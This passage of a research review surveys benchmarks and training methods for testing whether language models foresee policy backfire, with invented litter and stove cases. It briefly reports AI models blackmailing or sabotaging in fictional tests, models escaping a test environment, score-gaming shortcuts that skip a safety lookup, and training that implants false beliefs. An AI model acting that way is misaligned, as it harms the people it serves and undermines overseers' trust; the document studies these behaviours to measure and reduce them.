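A test of whether a model can foresee a backfire needs to include both interventions that backfire and sound ones that resemble them. *Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* (Shu, 2026) provides the closest existing benchmark, which covers 96 named public policies in eight fields, including housing, finance and migration.

For each policy, a table rates the direct benefit, the government's capacity to carry it out, and seven "channels" through which the policy could go wrong. The channels are capture by organized interests, gaming, burdens shifted onto others, instability, uncertainty, irreversibility and unequal effects. The table also gives the right action: implement, modify, pilot or block. Each action is right for 24 policies, so always recommending a pilot is right only 25 per cent of the time. In an earlier version,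 it would have been right 78 per cent of the time.

The overall score is

Q = 0.42R + 0.34M + 0.14E + 0.10B

where R is recall (the share of a policy's side effects that a method names), M gives partial credit for a similar action, E requires exactly the right action, and B measures what Shu calls burden-control efficiency.

| Method | Overall score | Recall | Exact action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy memo | 0.530 | 0.363 | 0.479 |
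| Cost-benefit analysis | 0.683 | 0.508 | 0.708 |
| "Generic LLM critique" | 0.770 | 0.663 | 0.750 |
| Risk register | 0.838 | 0.848 | 0.677 |
| Causal loops | 0.879 | 0.785 | 0.948 |
| Shu's simulator | 0.945 | 0.975 | 0.875 |

These scores are not evidence about language models. A program computes every method's answers by applying fixed rules to the table. Shu names no model or prompt, so even the "LLM critique" appears to be a rule. The hard part is reading about a policy and noticing that people could game it, and whoever filled in the table had already done that.

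The simulator's lead also depends on recall. It beats the causal-loop method by 0.066, but its better recall alone adds 0.080, so without recall it would come second. A method can get high recall by listing every possible problem. In a separate audit, the simulator named all seven channels for every policy, which gave it a recall of 1.0. Its precision, the share of named channels that were right, was only 0.42, so about three of the seven applied to a typical policy. Any method that always listed all seven would have scored the same. When Shu made the simulator choose two channels per policy, precision rose to 0.79 and recall fell to 0.74.

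Shu acknowledges that no independent experts coded the policies. A second check covered 32 of them but was internal. The benchmark also doesn't compare its recommended actions with what happened after governments adopted the policies.

### Policy questions put to language models

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four language models on 40 published policy findings. Twenty-one of the findings were counter-intuitive, including the rise in lateness after the Haifa day-care fine. The models answered 98.7 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but only 69.3 per cent of the questions with three options: an increase, a decrease or no significant change.

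The yes-or-no score is almost worthless, because the right answer to at least 13 of those 14 questions was "no". The three-way score was 94 per cent when the models had to list causal channels and confounding factors first, but 34 per cent when the prompt falsely claimed that analysts had found no effect. Across all models and prompts, only 39 per cent of answers about the day-care fine were right. But the best model, GPT-5.2, got 94.5 per cent of the counter-intuitive three-way questions right.

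The benchmark deliberately uses findings so prominent that they were probably in the models' training data. A high score could therefore reflect memorization, although the day-care result shows that models can still get a famous study wrong.

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 744 policy studies to test a different skill, designing a study to measure a policy's effect. The best model, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 out of 1. A model could choose the right statistical method without any idea of how people would respond to the policy.

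### Expert agreement and public perception

If nobody knows how a policy will turn out, researchers can compare a model's advice with that of experts. *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for homelessness. Its benchmark has 170 scenarios, mostly written by GPT-4.1, with four policy options each. Two experts from each of three cities ranked the options in ten local scenarios.

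| City | GPT-4.1 and an expert chose the same option | The two experts chose the same option |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% |
| South Bend, Indiana | 50% | 20% |

Random choices would agree 25 per cent of the time. In ten further scenarios not tied to a city, experts from different cities agreed 33 per cent of the time. Because the experts agreed so little, a model that matches one of them half the time may be doing as well as anyone could.

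Some of the disagreement is about values. For people living in their cars in South Bend, an expert preferred grants to help them move into housing, while GPT-4.1 preferred a supervised car park. The expert prioritised long-term independence and the model prioritised immediate safety, but neither made a factual mistake. Le Coz and colleagues told the experts that there was no single correct answer. The benchmark is therefore suited to studying priorities, but it can't show whether a model would identify the risk that a car park might draw people away from shelters.

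Le Coz and colleagues also simulated the effects of some recommendations in Barcelona. A language model translated each policy into changes in the simulated people's behaviour, so the results depend on that model's assumptions and cannot be used to check them.

An earlier approach measured how people perceive a policy's effects. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) used GPT-4 to write stories about harm from AI in the news media, then to rewrite each story as if the European Union's rules on labelling AI-generated content were in force. The 234 American raters judged the harm in the rewritten stories to be less severe, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale.

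This measures how convincing the stories were. Barnett and colleagues note that most of the stories assumed the law would be enforced effectively, and a story in which everyone obeys the law can hardly show how it might backfire. The method did produce one useful hint. Raters thought that news fatigue became slightly worse under the labelling law, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

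### A procedure for labelling cases

A test of mechanisms needs an answer key that two people can arrive at independently. The following procedure is a proposal that no existing benchmark uses. The coder writes down the target outcome and the counterfactual, then asks five questions about the intervention.

| Question | Label if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does it reward or punish something that people can change without improving the outcome? | Perverse incentive |
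| Does it make a service cheaper to use, in money, time or effort? | Rebound |
| Does it shift the cost of hidden carelessness or extra use to someone else, or make people feel better protected? | Moral hazard, or risk compensation |
| Can the unwanted activity move to another place, time, method or person? | Displacement |
| Does it weaken people's own motives, or provoke them to resist? | Crowding out, or reactance |

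A case can have several labels, or none. The coder also records how strong the evidence is, since a mechanism can be possible without having a noticeable effect. Four cases illustrate the coding.

| Intervention and target | Labels | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wider roads, to reduce congestion | Rebound; displacement | Rebound cancels most or all of the benefit; little traffic comes from other roads |
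| Late-pickup fine, to reduce lateness | Crowding out, or news that the centre is lenient | Backfired in Haifa; cause unresolved |
| Easier access to naloxone, to reduce deaths | Risk compensation | Possible, but poorly supported |
| Carbon price in one country, to reduce world emissions | Displacement | Usually a partial offset |

The fine is the hardest case to label. It made lateness more expensive, but parents may have minded being late less overall if they felt less guilty. A coder who treated less guilt like a lower price would label this rebound. The second question therefore covers only money, time and effort, and the last question covers guilt. None of the five mechanisms matches the news explanation, so the coder has to write it in.

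With naloxone, the coder should not count repeat overdoses among survivors as risk compensation. With the carbon price, lower demand at home can make coal cheaper abroad. This resembles rebound, but nothing has become more efficient and the emissions occur somewhere else, so the coder should record it as a second route to displacement.

Two people should label each case independently. Researchers usually report their agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance:

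kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 80 per cent of cases and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.6. Good agreement is hard to get. When three people checked which findings in He's benchmark were counter-intuitive, kappa was 0.32. In *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), two outsiders coded documents about AI evaluations, and kappa ranged from 0 to 0.35. They disagreed mainly about when a question applied, and less about what the documents stated. Coders of policy cases would therefore need worked examples for each question, including some where the answer is no.

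### A family of cases about litter

Real policies differ in many ways at once, so a model can get the right answer for the wrong reason. Invented cases can differ in only one condition. In the following family of cases, which is also a proposal, a council pays people to collect litter in a park. The park's gates close at night, and visitors don't know about the payments.

| How the scheme works | Right label | Reason |
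|---|---|---|
| The council pays 2 coins a bag, and nobody checks where the rubbish came from | Perverse incentive | Collectors can fill bags from their bins at home |
| It pays 2 coins a bag, and a warden watches collectors fill them | None | They can no longer cheat |
| It pays 10 coins an hour, and nobody checks the work | Moral hazard | Collectors can sit on a bench at the council's expense |
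| It pays 2 coins a bag, a warden watches, and the collectors have stopped cleaning the riverbank to do this work | Displacement | Litter builds up by the river |
| It pays collectors if a thorough surprise inspection finds the park clean, and nobody watches them work | None | Only a clean park earns money |

A model that flags every payment will get both clean cases wrong, and one that checks only for a warden will get the last two wrong.

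The details about gates and visitors rule out other mechanisms. If the park stayed open, a collector could tip her household rubbish on the grass at night and let the warden watch her pick it up in the morning. If visitors knew about the scheme, they might drop more litter because someone else would clear it up, which is moral hazard. Without these details, a model could be marked wrong for a sensible answer.

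Two cases can have the same label but opposite outcomes. Suppose the park stays open, visitors leave 100 bags of litter a week, and collectors pick up 60. The collectors also tip 200 bags of their own rubbish in the park so they can be paid for collecting it, but leave a tenth of it behind. The park ends the week with 60 bags of litter, which is still better than 100. If they tip 900 bags and leave a tenth, it ends with 130, and the scheme has backfired. Both cases are labelled "perverse incentive", but the offset share rises from 0.33 to 1.5. Questions like these test whether a model can connect a mechanism with its size, but not whether it can forecast, because the case supplies all the figures.

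### Controls for contamination

Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination, each of which needs its own control. Keeping a test private, as is commonly advised, prevents only one of them.

| Type | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Someone posts the litter cases online, and a model trains on them | Keep the cases private |
| Derivative | A private question retells the Haifa study, which the model has read | Write questions that no single published source answers |
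| Temporal | A model "forecasts" a trial whose result came out before its training ended | Use later results |
| Distributional | A new story about a bounty on wasps follows the familiar cobra plot | Change names, numbers and irrelevant details, and compare the scores |
| Acquired | The model looks up the answer during the test | Cut off web access and read the record of what the model did |

Vivalt's study used later results and blocked web access. Invented cases avoid the derivative and temporal problems but are especially vulnerable to the distributional one. If a model got 90 per cent of 50 familiar-looking bounty cases right, but only 60 per cent of 50 cases that disguised the same structure, the gap of 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16, would be good evidence that the model relies on the familiar plot.

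Web access can spoil a test even if the model never finds the answer key. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that finding the article a question is based on can narrow the search enough to let a model skip the reasoning. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when models taking a cybersecurity test with relaxed safety settings broke out of their test environment. Angulo and colleagues audited 41 documents and found none that addressed all five types of contamination.

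### Scoring

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. It recommends that researchers define what they are testing, score its parts separately, hold some questions back, analyse errors and report uncertainty. These principles are accepted, but developers often ignore them. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Applying the principles to questions about why interventions backfire requires some choices that nobody has tested.

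The test can begin with an open question, such as what the council should know before it adopts the plan, so that the labels don't give the model a hint. Human graders, or a model whose grading people have checked, can record whether the answer contains the right warning. The test can then show the labels and ask which apply.

The score for labels should include precision as well as recall. A model that ticked all five kinds of mechanism for every litter case would find all three correct labels but tick 25 boxes, so its precision would be 12 per cent. The model should also be able to answer "none". *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (2026) found that adding a "benign" option to a bias detection task cut false alarms on neutral texts from 84 to 60 per cent, though the models still flagged most of these texts. A stricter score would give credit only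 if a model labels every case in a family correctly.

A test should score a model's predictions of the direction and size of an intervention's effect separately. In *CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests models on a strategy game, most of the 11 models predicted direction better than chance but estimated size poorly. For direction, the model should choose between better, worse and no detectable effect, and each answer should be correct about equally often. For size, researchers should use real trials and compare the model's errors with the errors from always predicting zero.

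**Confidence.** The model should state the probability, p, that an intervention will backfire. The Brier score, an established measure, is the average of

(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the intervention backfired and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving her honest probability. On questions with four options, someone who guesses at random and says she is 25 per cent confident scores 0.1875, according to *ConfidenceBench* (2026).

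Forecasts of backfire need a tougher comparison because backfire is rare. If 5 per cent of interventions backfire, a forecaster who knows nothing about them can score 0.0475 by saying "5 per cent" every time. The adviser who warned about 330 of 1,000 interventions would score 0.29 if she stated every judgement as a certainty. If she used the same knowledge to give a probability of 14 per cent to those she flagged and 0.7 per cent to the rest, she would score 0.044, slightly better than the forecaster who always says 5 per cent.

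A test can also reward a model for admitting ignorance. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a rule that gives 0.15 points for a right answer, deducts 0.85 for a wrong one and gives nothing for "I don't know". Answering then raises the expected score only if the model has more than an 85 per cent chance of being right. Since a model may know the answer but misread the rule, researchers should try several wordings. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) expresses a 75 per cent threshold both as a penalty of 3 points for a mistake and as a reward of 0.75 points for "I don't know".

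**False alarms.** Researchers should report the share of backfires a model catches and the share of sound interventions it wrongly flags. The share of its warnings that are right would be misleading on its own, because it depends on how common backfire is. If half the test cases backfire, a model that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest will be right in 90 per cent of its warnings. In a field where backfire is rare, its warnings would be right far less often.

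All these scores need margins of error based on the number of separate cases. The benchmark by He includes 8,000 answers but covers only 40 findings, and accuracy depended more on the finding than on the model or the prompt. Taking the majority of ten answers to each question raised accuracy by less than a percentage point, because the models tended to repeat the same mistakes. The five litter cases are also closely related, so 20 families of cases on different subjects would be more informative than 100 variations on the park case.

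## How these mechanisms could be taught to a model

A model that mislabels the litter cases might need only a better prompt, or further training. Nobody seems to have taught a model the five mechanisms and then checked its forecasts for new policies, so the evidence comes from related tasks, such as bidding in auctions, answering surveys and predicting the news.

### Prompts and checklists

The easiest method is to put a checklist in the prompt, such as the five labelling questions. A checklist can only help a model use knowledge it already has. In He's test of 40 famous policy findings, models did better when the prompt made them list causal channels first. But a checklist can change what a model writes without improving its decisions.

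In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) measured both in simulated auctions. Three bidders each submit a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth. Suppose it is worth $30 to a bidder whose strongest rival bids $25. She gets it for $25 if she bids $30, but loses it if she bids $24. Bidding lower can't save her money, because her own bid doesn't set the price she pays. The four models tested still often bid too low, and usually explained this as a way to keep a profit margin.

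| Addition to the prompt | Change in the models' explanations | Average bidding error |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the worst case for each bid | Worst-case language rises from 2% to 43% | $3.24 before, $3.07 after |
| Your bid determines whether you win, not what you pay | None of 600 explanations repeats the point | $3.20 before, $1.95 after |
| An outline of what happens if the bid wins or loses | Mentions of the payment rule stay at 33% | $3.20 before, $1.29 after |
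| Consider what the other bidders will do | Talk of opponents rises from 28% to 43% | $3.16 before, $3.93 after |

The worst-case prompt had no detectable effect on bids overall, and prompting the models to think about opponents made bids worse. The two prompts that helped both stated the fact that makes an honest bid safe. Their benefits narrowly miss statistical significance after a correction for all 20 prompts in the study. The four models were also old, such as GPT-4o, and Zhu and colleagues note that more capable models already bid close to the item's value.

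Telling a model to "consider perverse incentives" resembles the worst-case prompt. A council that gets a page about perverse incentives in reply should not assume the forecast has improved. Telling the model that anyone can breed a snake for 6 coins is more like the prompts that worked, but someone first has to find out how much breeding a snake costs.

### Comparing two cases

People learn a principle better from two cases if they compare them. Dedre Gentner, Jeffrey Loewenstein and Leigh Thompson showed this with negotiation strategies such as the contingent contract, in which two sides who disagree about the future let the terms depend on what happens. In their 1999 experiment, management students who compared two cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in a later negotiation as students who studied the same cases separately. In later experiments, people were more likely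 to apply the strategy when they had more guidance in comparing the cases.

A prompt could describe Hanoi's rat bounty and the carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, then ask what they have in common. One involves rats and the other an industrial gas, but both pay people for each unit of harm removed when those people can produce more of it. Hanoi's bounty and Delhi's cobra bounty would make a worse pair, because a model might conclude that the problem lies in colonial officials or animals.

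It is unclear whether models benefit from comparing cases as the students did. In the EconCausal tests, seeing a related study made models less accurate when its result differed from the right answer. A comparison should therefore also include a case where the mechanism does not operate, such as a bounty on vipers that cost more to raise than the bounty pays.

### Documents that explain the reasons

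Fine-tuning can affect all of a model's conversations, rather than just one as a prompt does. In one method, a language model produces thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if some fact were true, and developers train another model on them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared models trained on 10,000 such documents per fact with models that received the fact in the prompt. The prompted models gave up the fact more easily when a user argued back, as an official attached to a plan might. But the method also works for false facts, so it could teach a model that the legend of Delhi's cobras is true as effectively as it could teach when a bounty makes breeding pests profitable.

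The best evidence that reasons carry over to new situations concerns ethics. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research, as they sometimes did in fictional tests. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations very similar to the tests, which reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the examples also gave ethical reasons for the behaviour.

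Training on conversations in which Claude advised users about their own dilemmas worked even better. It used one twenty-eighth as much text to match the best result from training on examples that resembled the test, and the resulting model also behaved better in a broader assessment.

By analogy, a model might learn more from an explanation of why one bounty failed than from a hundred bounties labelled "backfire". The analogy is imperfect, because a model can pass the ethical tests by always declining to do harm, while a forecaster has to tell bounties that will work from those that will backfire. Some of the benefit may also come from the general quality of the answers, since the ones that gave reasons were better written. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude revised the advice, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 per cent.

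They also worried that a model might recite its training documents without acting on them. Reassuringly, the models that remembered the documents best also behaved best. But models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. A model taught about risk compensation might explain the theory correctly and still ignore it when forecasting the effect of a helmet law.

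Another weakness is that a model can do well on one-step questions and still fail when it has to combine steps. Xu (2026), in *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides*, taught a small model two invented numerical rules. One version of the model wrote its own practice answers from a description of the rules alone, and the other wrote them with the help of a worked solution. Both versions answered 87.5 per cent of new one-step questions correctly. On questions that required using the same rule twice in a row, the version that had practised without worked solutions got 58.3 per cent right and the other got 23.6 per cent. Forecasting a policy's effects often takes several steps, as when a bounty leads people to breed snakes and its cancellation leads them to release the snakes. Evaluations of training should therefore include multi-step questions as well as one-step ones.

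### Training on experiments

Results from experiments might show how strong a mechanism is in practice, which an explanation of it does not. Kolluri and colleagues built SocSci210, a collection of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 American survey experiments. They fine-tuned two small models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. The table gives the results for one of them, Qwen2.5-14B. Accuracy includes partial credit, so an answer one point off on a seven-point scale scores 83 per cent.

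| Source of the predictions | Accuracy for individuals | Distance from the real spread of answers (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Model trained on people's answers | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Model trained on contrasting pairs of people | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| Guesses spread evenly over the scale | 61.2% | 0.203 |
| Real answers, resampled | – | 0.125 |

Before training, the spread of the model's answers was no more realistic than that of random guesses. Training on people's answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between the model and resampled human data, but made predictions for individuals worse. This can happen because matching the spread of a group's answers can increase the error for each person. If half of a group answers 1 and half answers 7, a model that always predicts 4 is always off by 3 points, while a model that reproduces the split will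 often be off by 6.

The contrasting pairs taught the model to prefer one person's answer over the answer of someone with a different background who had read the same message. This is a kind of comparison training, but it compares people instead of interventions.

These scores do not measure whether a model predicts the effect of an intervention. Suppose a message raises support for a policy from 50 to 54 points. A model that predicts 52 both with and without the message is only 2 points off each time, but it misses the effect. Predictions of 60 and 64 would each be 10 points off, yet they would get the effect exactly right.

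*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* examined this problem in two field trials of COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on related trials and surveys, on a pilot sample of a fifth of the trial's own participants or villages, or on both. They compared the models' predictions with results for participants the models had not seen. Among those participants in Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor had raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points.

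| Forecast | Effect of the Swedish payment (points) | Typical error, Sweden (points) | Typical error, Ghana (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained on related studies | −5 to 45 | 8.0–19.1 | 1.1–22.1 |
| Models trained on the pilot | 1.6 to 2.8 | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates | 2.6 | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| "No effect" every time | 0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |

After training on the pilot, the models usually predicted the share of people vaccinated in each group to within the margin of chance. But they predicted effects no better than always guessing "no effect" would. They had mostly copied the pilot data, including its chance patterns. In Ghana, where people in the same village tended to make the same choice about vaccination, the models had largely learned the names of the pilot villages where people got vaccinated.

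The lowest error in Ghana, 1.1 points, came from a model whose original training data may have included the published results. The trials were also so small that chance alone could produce an error of 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana, so even a model that had learned the true effects might not have scored noticeably better than the others.

In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) report better results for a model called Chiron. They trained it partly on 63 experiments from psychology and management journals and tested it on 15 others. Because journals rarely publish participants' individual answers, they created virtual participants whose answers matched the published averages and spreads. Chiron predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 90.5 per cent of comparisons. Its average error was 0.22 standard deviations, compared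 with 1.3 to 3.9 for leading general-purpose models.

Those models did so badly partly because their simulated people give answers that are too alike. If a message raises answers by 0.2 points and real answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, the same rise is an effect of 2 standard deviations. Vivalt avoided this problem by asking models to estimate the effect directly.

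Beating the simulations is therefore a weak test, and a comparison with a prediction of "no effect" would be more informative. An error of 0.22 is also large for policy work, where many real effects are smaller. The experiments used imagined scenarios, so Chiron's success does not contradict the failure in Ghana and Sweden, where researchers checked official records to see who had been vaccinated.

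### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for accurately predicting events that have already happened but it has not read about. The reward can be 1 minus the Brier score, so that honest probabilities receive the highest reward on average.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, used five versions of the reward to train an open model on 7,076 questions about news events, then tested it on 965 others. With the best version for each measure, the gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 11 to 4 percentage points. The chance that the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't rose only from 72 to 75 per cent. The training mainly taught the model how confident to be, and helped it much less to tell which events would happen.

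In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a small model search for evidence during training, using 2,113 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The trained model scored 0.254 on new questions (lower is better), slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and at about a twentieth of the cost. But answering "50 per cent" every time would have scored 0.25, and the market's own prices scored 0.189. Afifi and colleagues had hidden these prices from the models, and even models that could see the prices did not reliably beat them.

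*FutureWorld* (2026) also found that forecasts improved over eight days of training on real outcomes. But *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that using already resolved questions risks contamination.

News questions have a deeper limitation for teaching cause and effect, because their answers do not include what would have happened without the intervention. A model rewarded for predicting a town's water use could do well by learning about the weather. To reward it for predicting the sprinkler rule's effect, developers would need randomized trials or other sound estimates of that effect, which are far scarcer than news events.

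### A perfect score by the wrong route

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) demonstrated another danger of rewarding outcomes, using the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. The game builds on Holmström's theory of teams, in which people make too little effort when others get most of the benefit.

In the basic version, two language models each choose from a list of options with visible values. One option on each list is secretly unsafe, and the right choice is the most valuable safe one. Only the other player can find out which option is unsafe, and to do so it must pay a fee and give up the chance to earn a reward for a small task of its own. It can then post a warning before both players choose.

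A player's own task is worth 0.35, a right final choice 0.15, and success by both players 0.50. Looking up the partner's danger costs 0.10. The average score per player depends on the route they take:

| What both players do | Score |
|---|---|
| Do their own tasks and choose wrongly | 0.35 |
| Look up each other's danger, warn and choose rightly | 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55 |
| Do their own tasks and guess rightly | 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.00 |

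Malenfant had always made the most valuable option the unsafe one, and the instructions did not mention this. A player who noticed could guess reliably by choosing the second most valuable option, without ever looking anything up.

Malenfant then used an automatic method in which a model reviewed its earlier games and scores and rewrote its own instructions. For the model Muse Spark 1.1, the share of games in which both players chose correctly rose from 22 to 100 per cent, while the share of opportunities on which it looked up the danger fell from 51 per cent to almost zero. The model had found the pattern linking an option's safety to its value. Malenfant next kept the instructions fixed and changed this pattern, first by making safety unrelated to value and then by making the unsafe option the least valuable one.

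| Muse Spark 1.1: games in which both players chose rightly | Original pattern | No pattern | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 22.2% | 89.1% | 100% |
| Instructions optimized for the score | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Instructions optimized with CREDIT | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same method produced three sets of instructions for Claude Opus 4.8. All three scored 100 per cent at first, but only one kept working when the pattern changed. That one made the model look up the danger every time, while the other two relied on the pattern and failed as Muse's instructions had.

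CREDIT, Malenfant's alternative, tests whether a lookup improves the score. It creates four versions of each game with the same visible text but different unsafe options, so no rule based on the text can be right in all four. It then replays each version with and without the lookup, and rewards the lookup only if it raised the score every time. With the resulting instructions, Muse and Opus looked up the danger, passed it on and chose correctly in every test game, whatever the pattern.

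The method helped weaker models less. OLMo-7B looked up the danger 99 per cent of the time, but both players chose correctly in only 42 per cent of games under the original pattern, because warnings got lost or the other player ignored them. CREDIT also requires somebody to know which route is right. It can also teach a habit that persists after it stops being useful. Under the reversed pattern, Opus kept paying for lookups although it would have chosen just as well without them.

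Both optimization methods changed only the models' instructions. Malenfant also changed the weights of some models by training them on examples of the full route. SmolLM3-3B's success rate rose from under 1 per cent to 65 per cent. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B learned to look up the danger about three-quarters of the times it could, but it still almost never succeeded because it had learned only that one step of the route.

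Another of Malenfant's experiments varied a player's share of the team's reward while a scripted partner did its part. At a fee of 0.10, looking up the danger costs the player 0.45 in total, so a selfish player would do it only for a share above 45 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at almost exactly the predicted share. Claude Fable 5 worked out the payoffs correctly but still looked up the danger in 98 per cent of the cases where it lost by doing so. A forecaster who asked Fable what it would do in an employee's place could therefore miss moral hazard that real employees would show.

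### A training example

A model could take the same kind of shortcut with policies. If every bounty in a training set backfires and every congestion charge works, the model can answer every question correctly by checking for the word "bounty". The remedy, as in CREDIT, is to pair each case with a near-identical one that has a different answer. The following invented pair could be used in a prompt, a training document or a set of scored questions.

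| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Case | To reduce winter smoke, a city pays 50 coins for each wood stove that residents hand in, up to 1,000 stoves. Scrap dealers sell broken stoves for 20 coins. Nobody checks whether a stove was in use. Every home has electric heating, and nobody may install another wood stove. |
| Mechanism | Perverse incentive: a resident can buy a broken stove, hand it in and gain 30 coins. |
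| Conditions | A broken stove costs less than the reward, and the city pays for it as if it had been in use. |
| Forecast | If 600 of the 1,000 stoves are broken, the city removes only 400 sources of smoke. The offset share is 0.6. The plan wastes money but does not backfire, because a broken stove produces no smoke. |
| Matched case | Everything is the same, except that a city worker collects each stove from the home and pays only after disconnecting it from a chimney in use. |
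| Why the mechanism fails | A broken stove from a dealer no longer earns anything. |
| Forecast for the matched case | The city removes up to 1,000 sources of smoke, with no offset from false claims. |

If the results for Claude's ethical training apply here, the explanation matters as well as the labels. The forecast also separates whether an intervention creates a perverse incentive from whether it backfires. A model trained only on famous disasters would tend to confuse the two.

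A single pair could teach the model a new shortcut, that any inspection makes a scheme safe. A third version should therefore include a worker who weighs each stove but does not ask where it came from. A fourth could make the plan backfire, for instance by letting residents use the payment to buy a smokier stove. The same structure should then be repeated in other subjects, with some kept back for testing.

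### Pessimism and political slant

A training set in which half the interventions backfire is good for teaching a model to distinguish those that backfire from those that don't, but it also teaches that backfire is common. The adviser whose warnings were right 14 per cent of the time, when 5 per cent of interventions backfired, would be right 75 per cent of the time in such a set. A model that applied the higher figure to real cases would alarm councils about many sound plans. The results of Turtel and colleagues suggest that models pick up such frequencies. Only 27 per cent of their training questions had the answer "yes", and after training the model gave low probabilities more often. That helped on test questions with a similar share of "yes" answers, but would hurt where "yes" was more common. Developers could use balanced pairs to teach the mechanisms, then train the model to estimate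 probabilities on cases in realistic proportions, including many with no detectable effect.

The choice of cases could introduce a political slant. People who favour free markets wrote much of the popular work on backfire, and a model trained on it might learn that government programmes fail. Kutasov and colleagues found that stories about well-behaved AI systems improved Claude's conduct in situations the stories never mentioned. The effect of a large set of stories about failed programmes could spread just as widely, though nobody seems to have tested this.

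The existing slant runs the other way, since most models in the study of economic findings did better when the evidence favoured government intervention. Adding only cases of failed intervention might overcorrect, so that models do better when the evidence goes against it. A better set of examples would show each mechanism in policies that different parties support. Moral hazard, for example, can follow from rescuing banks or insuring workers, and perverse incentives can arise from tax breaks for companies or benefits for poor families.

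Developers can also check a model for slant by giving it the same plan twice, attributed once to a trade union and once to a business association. If nothing else differs, the forecast should be the same.
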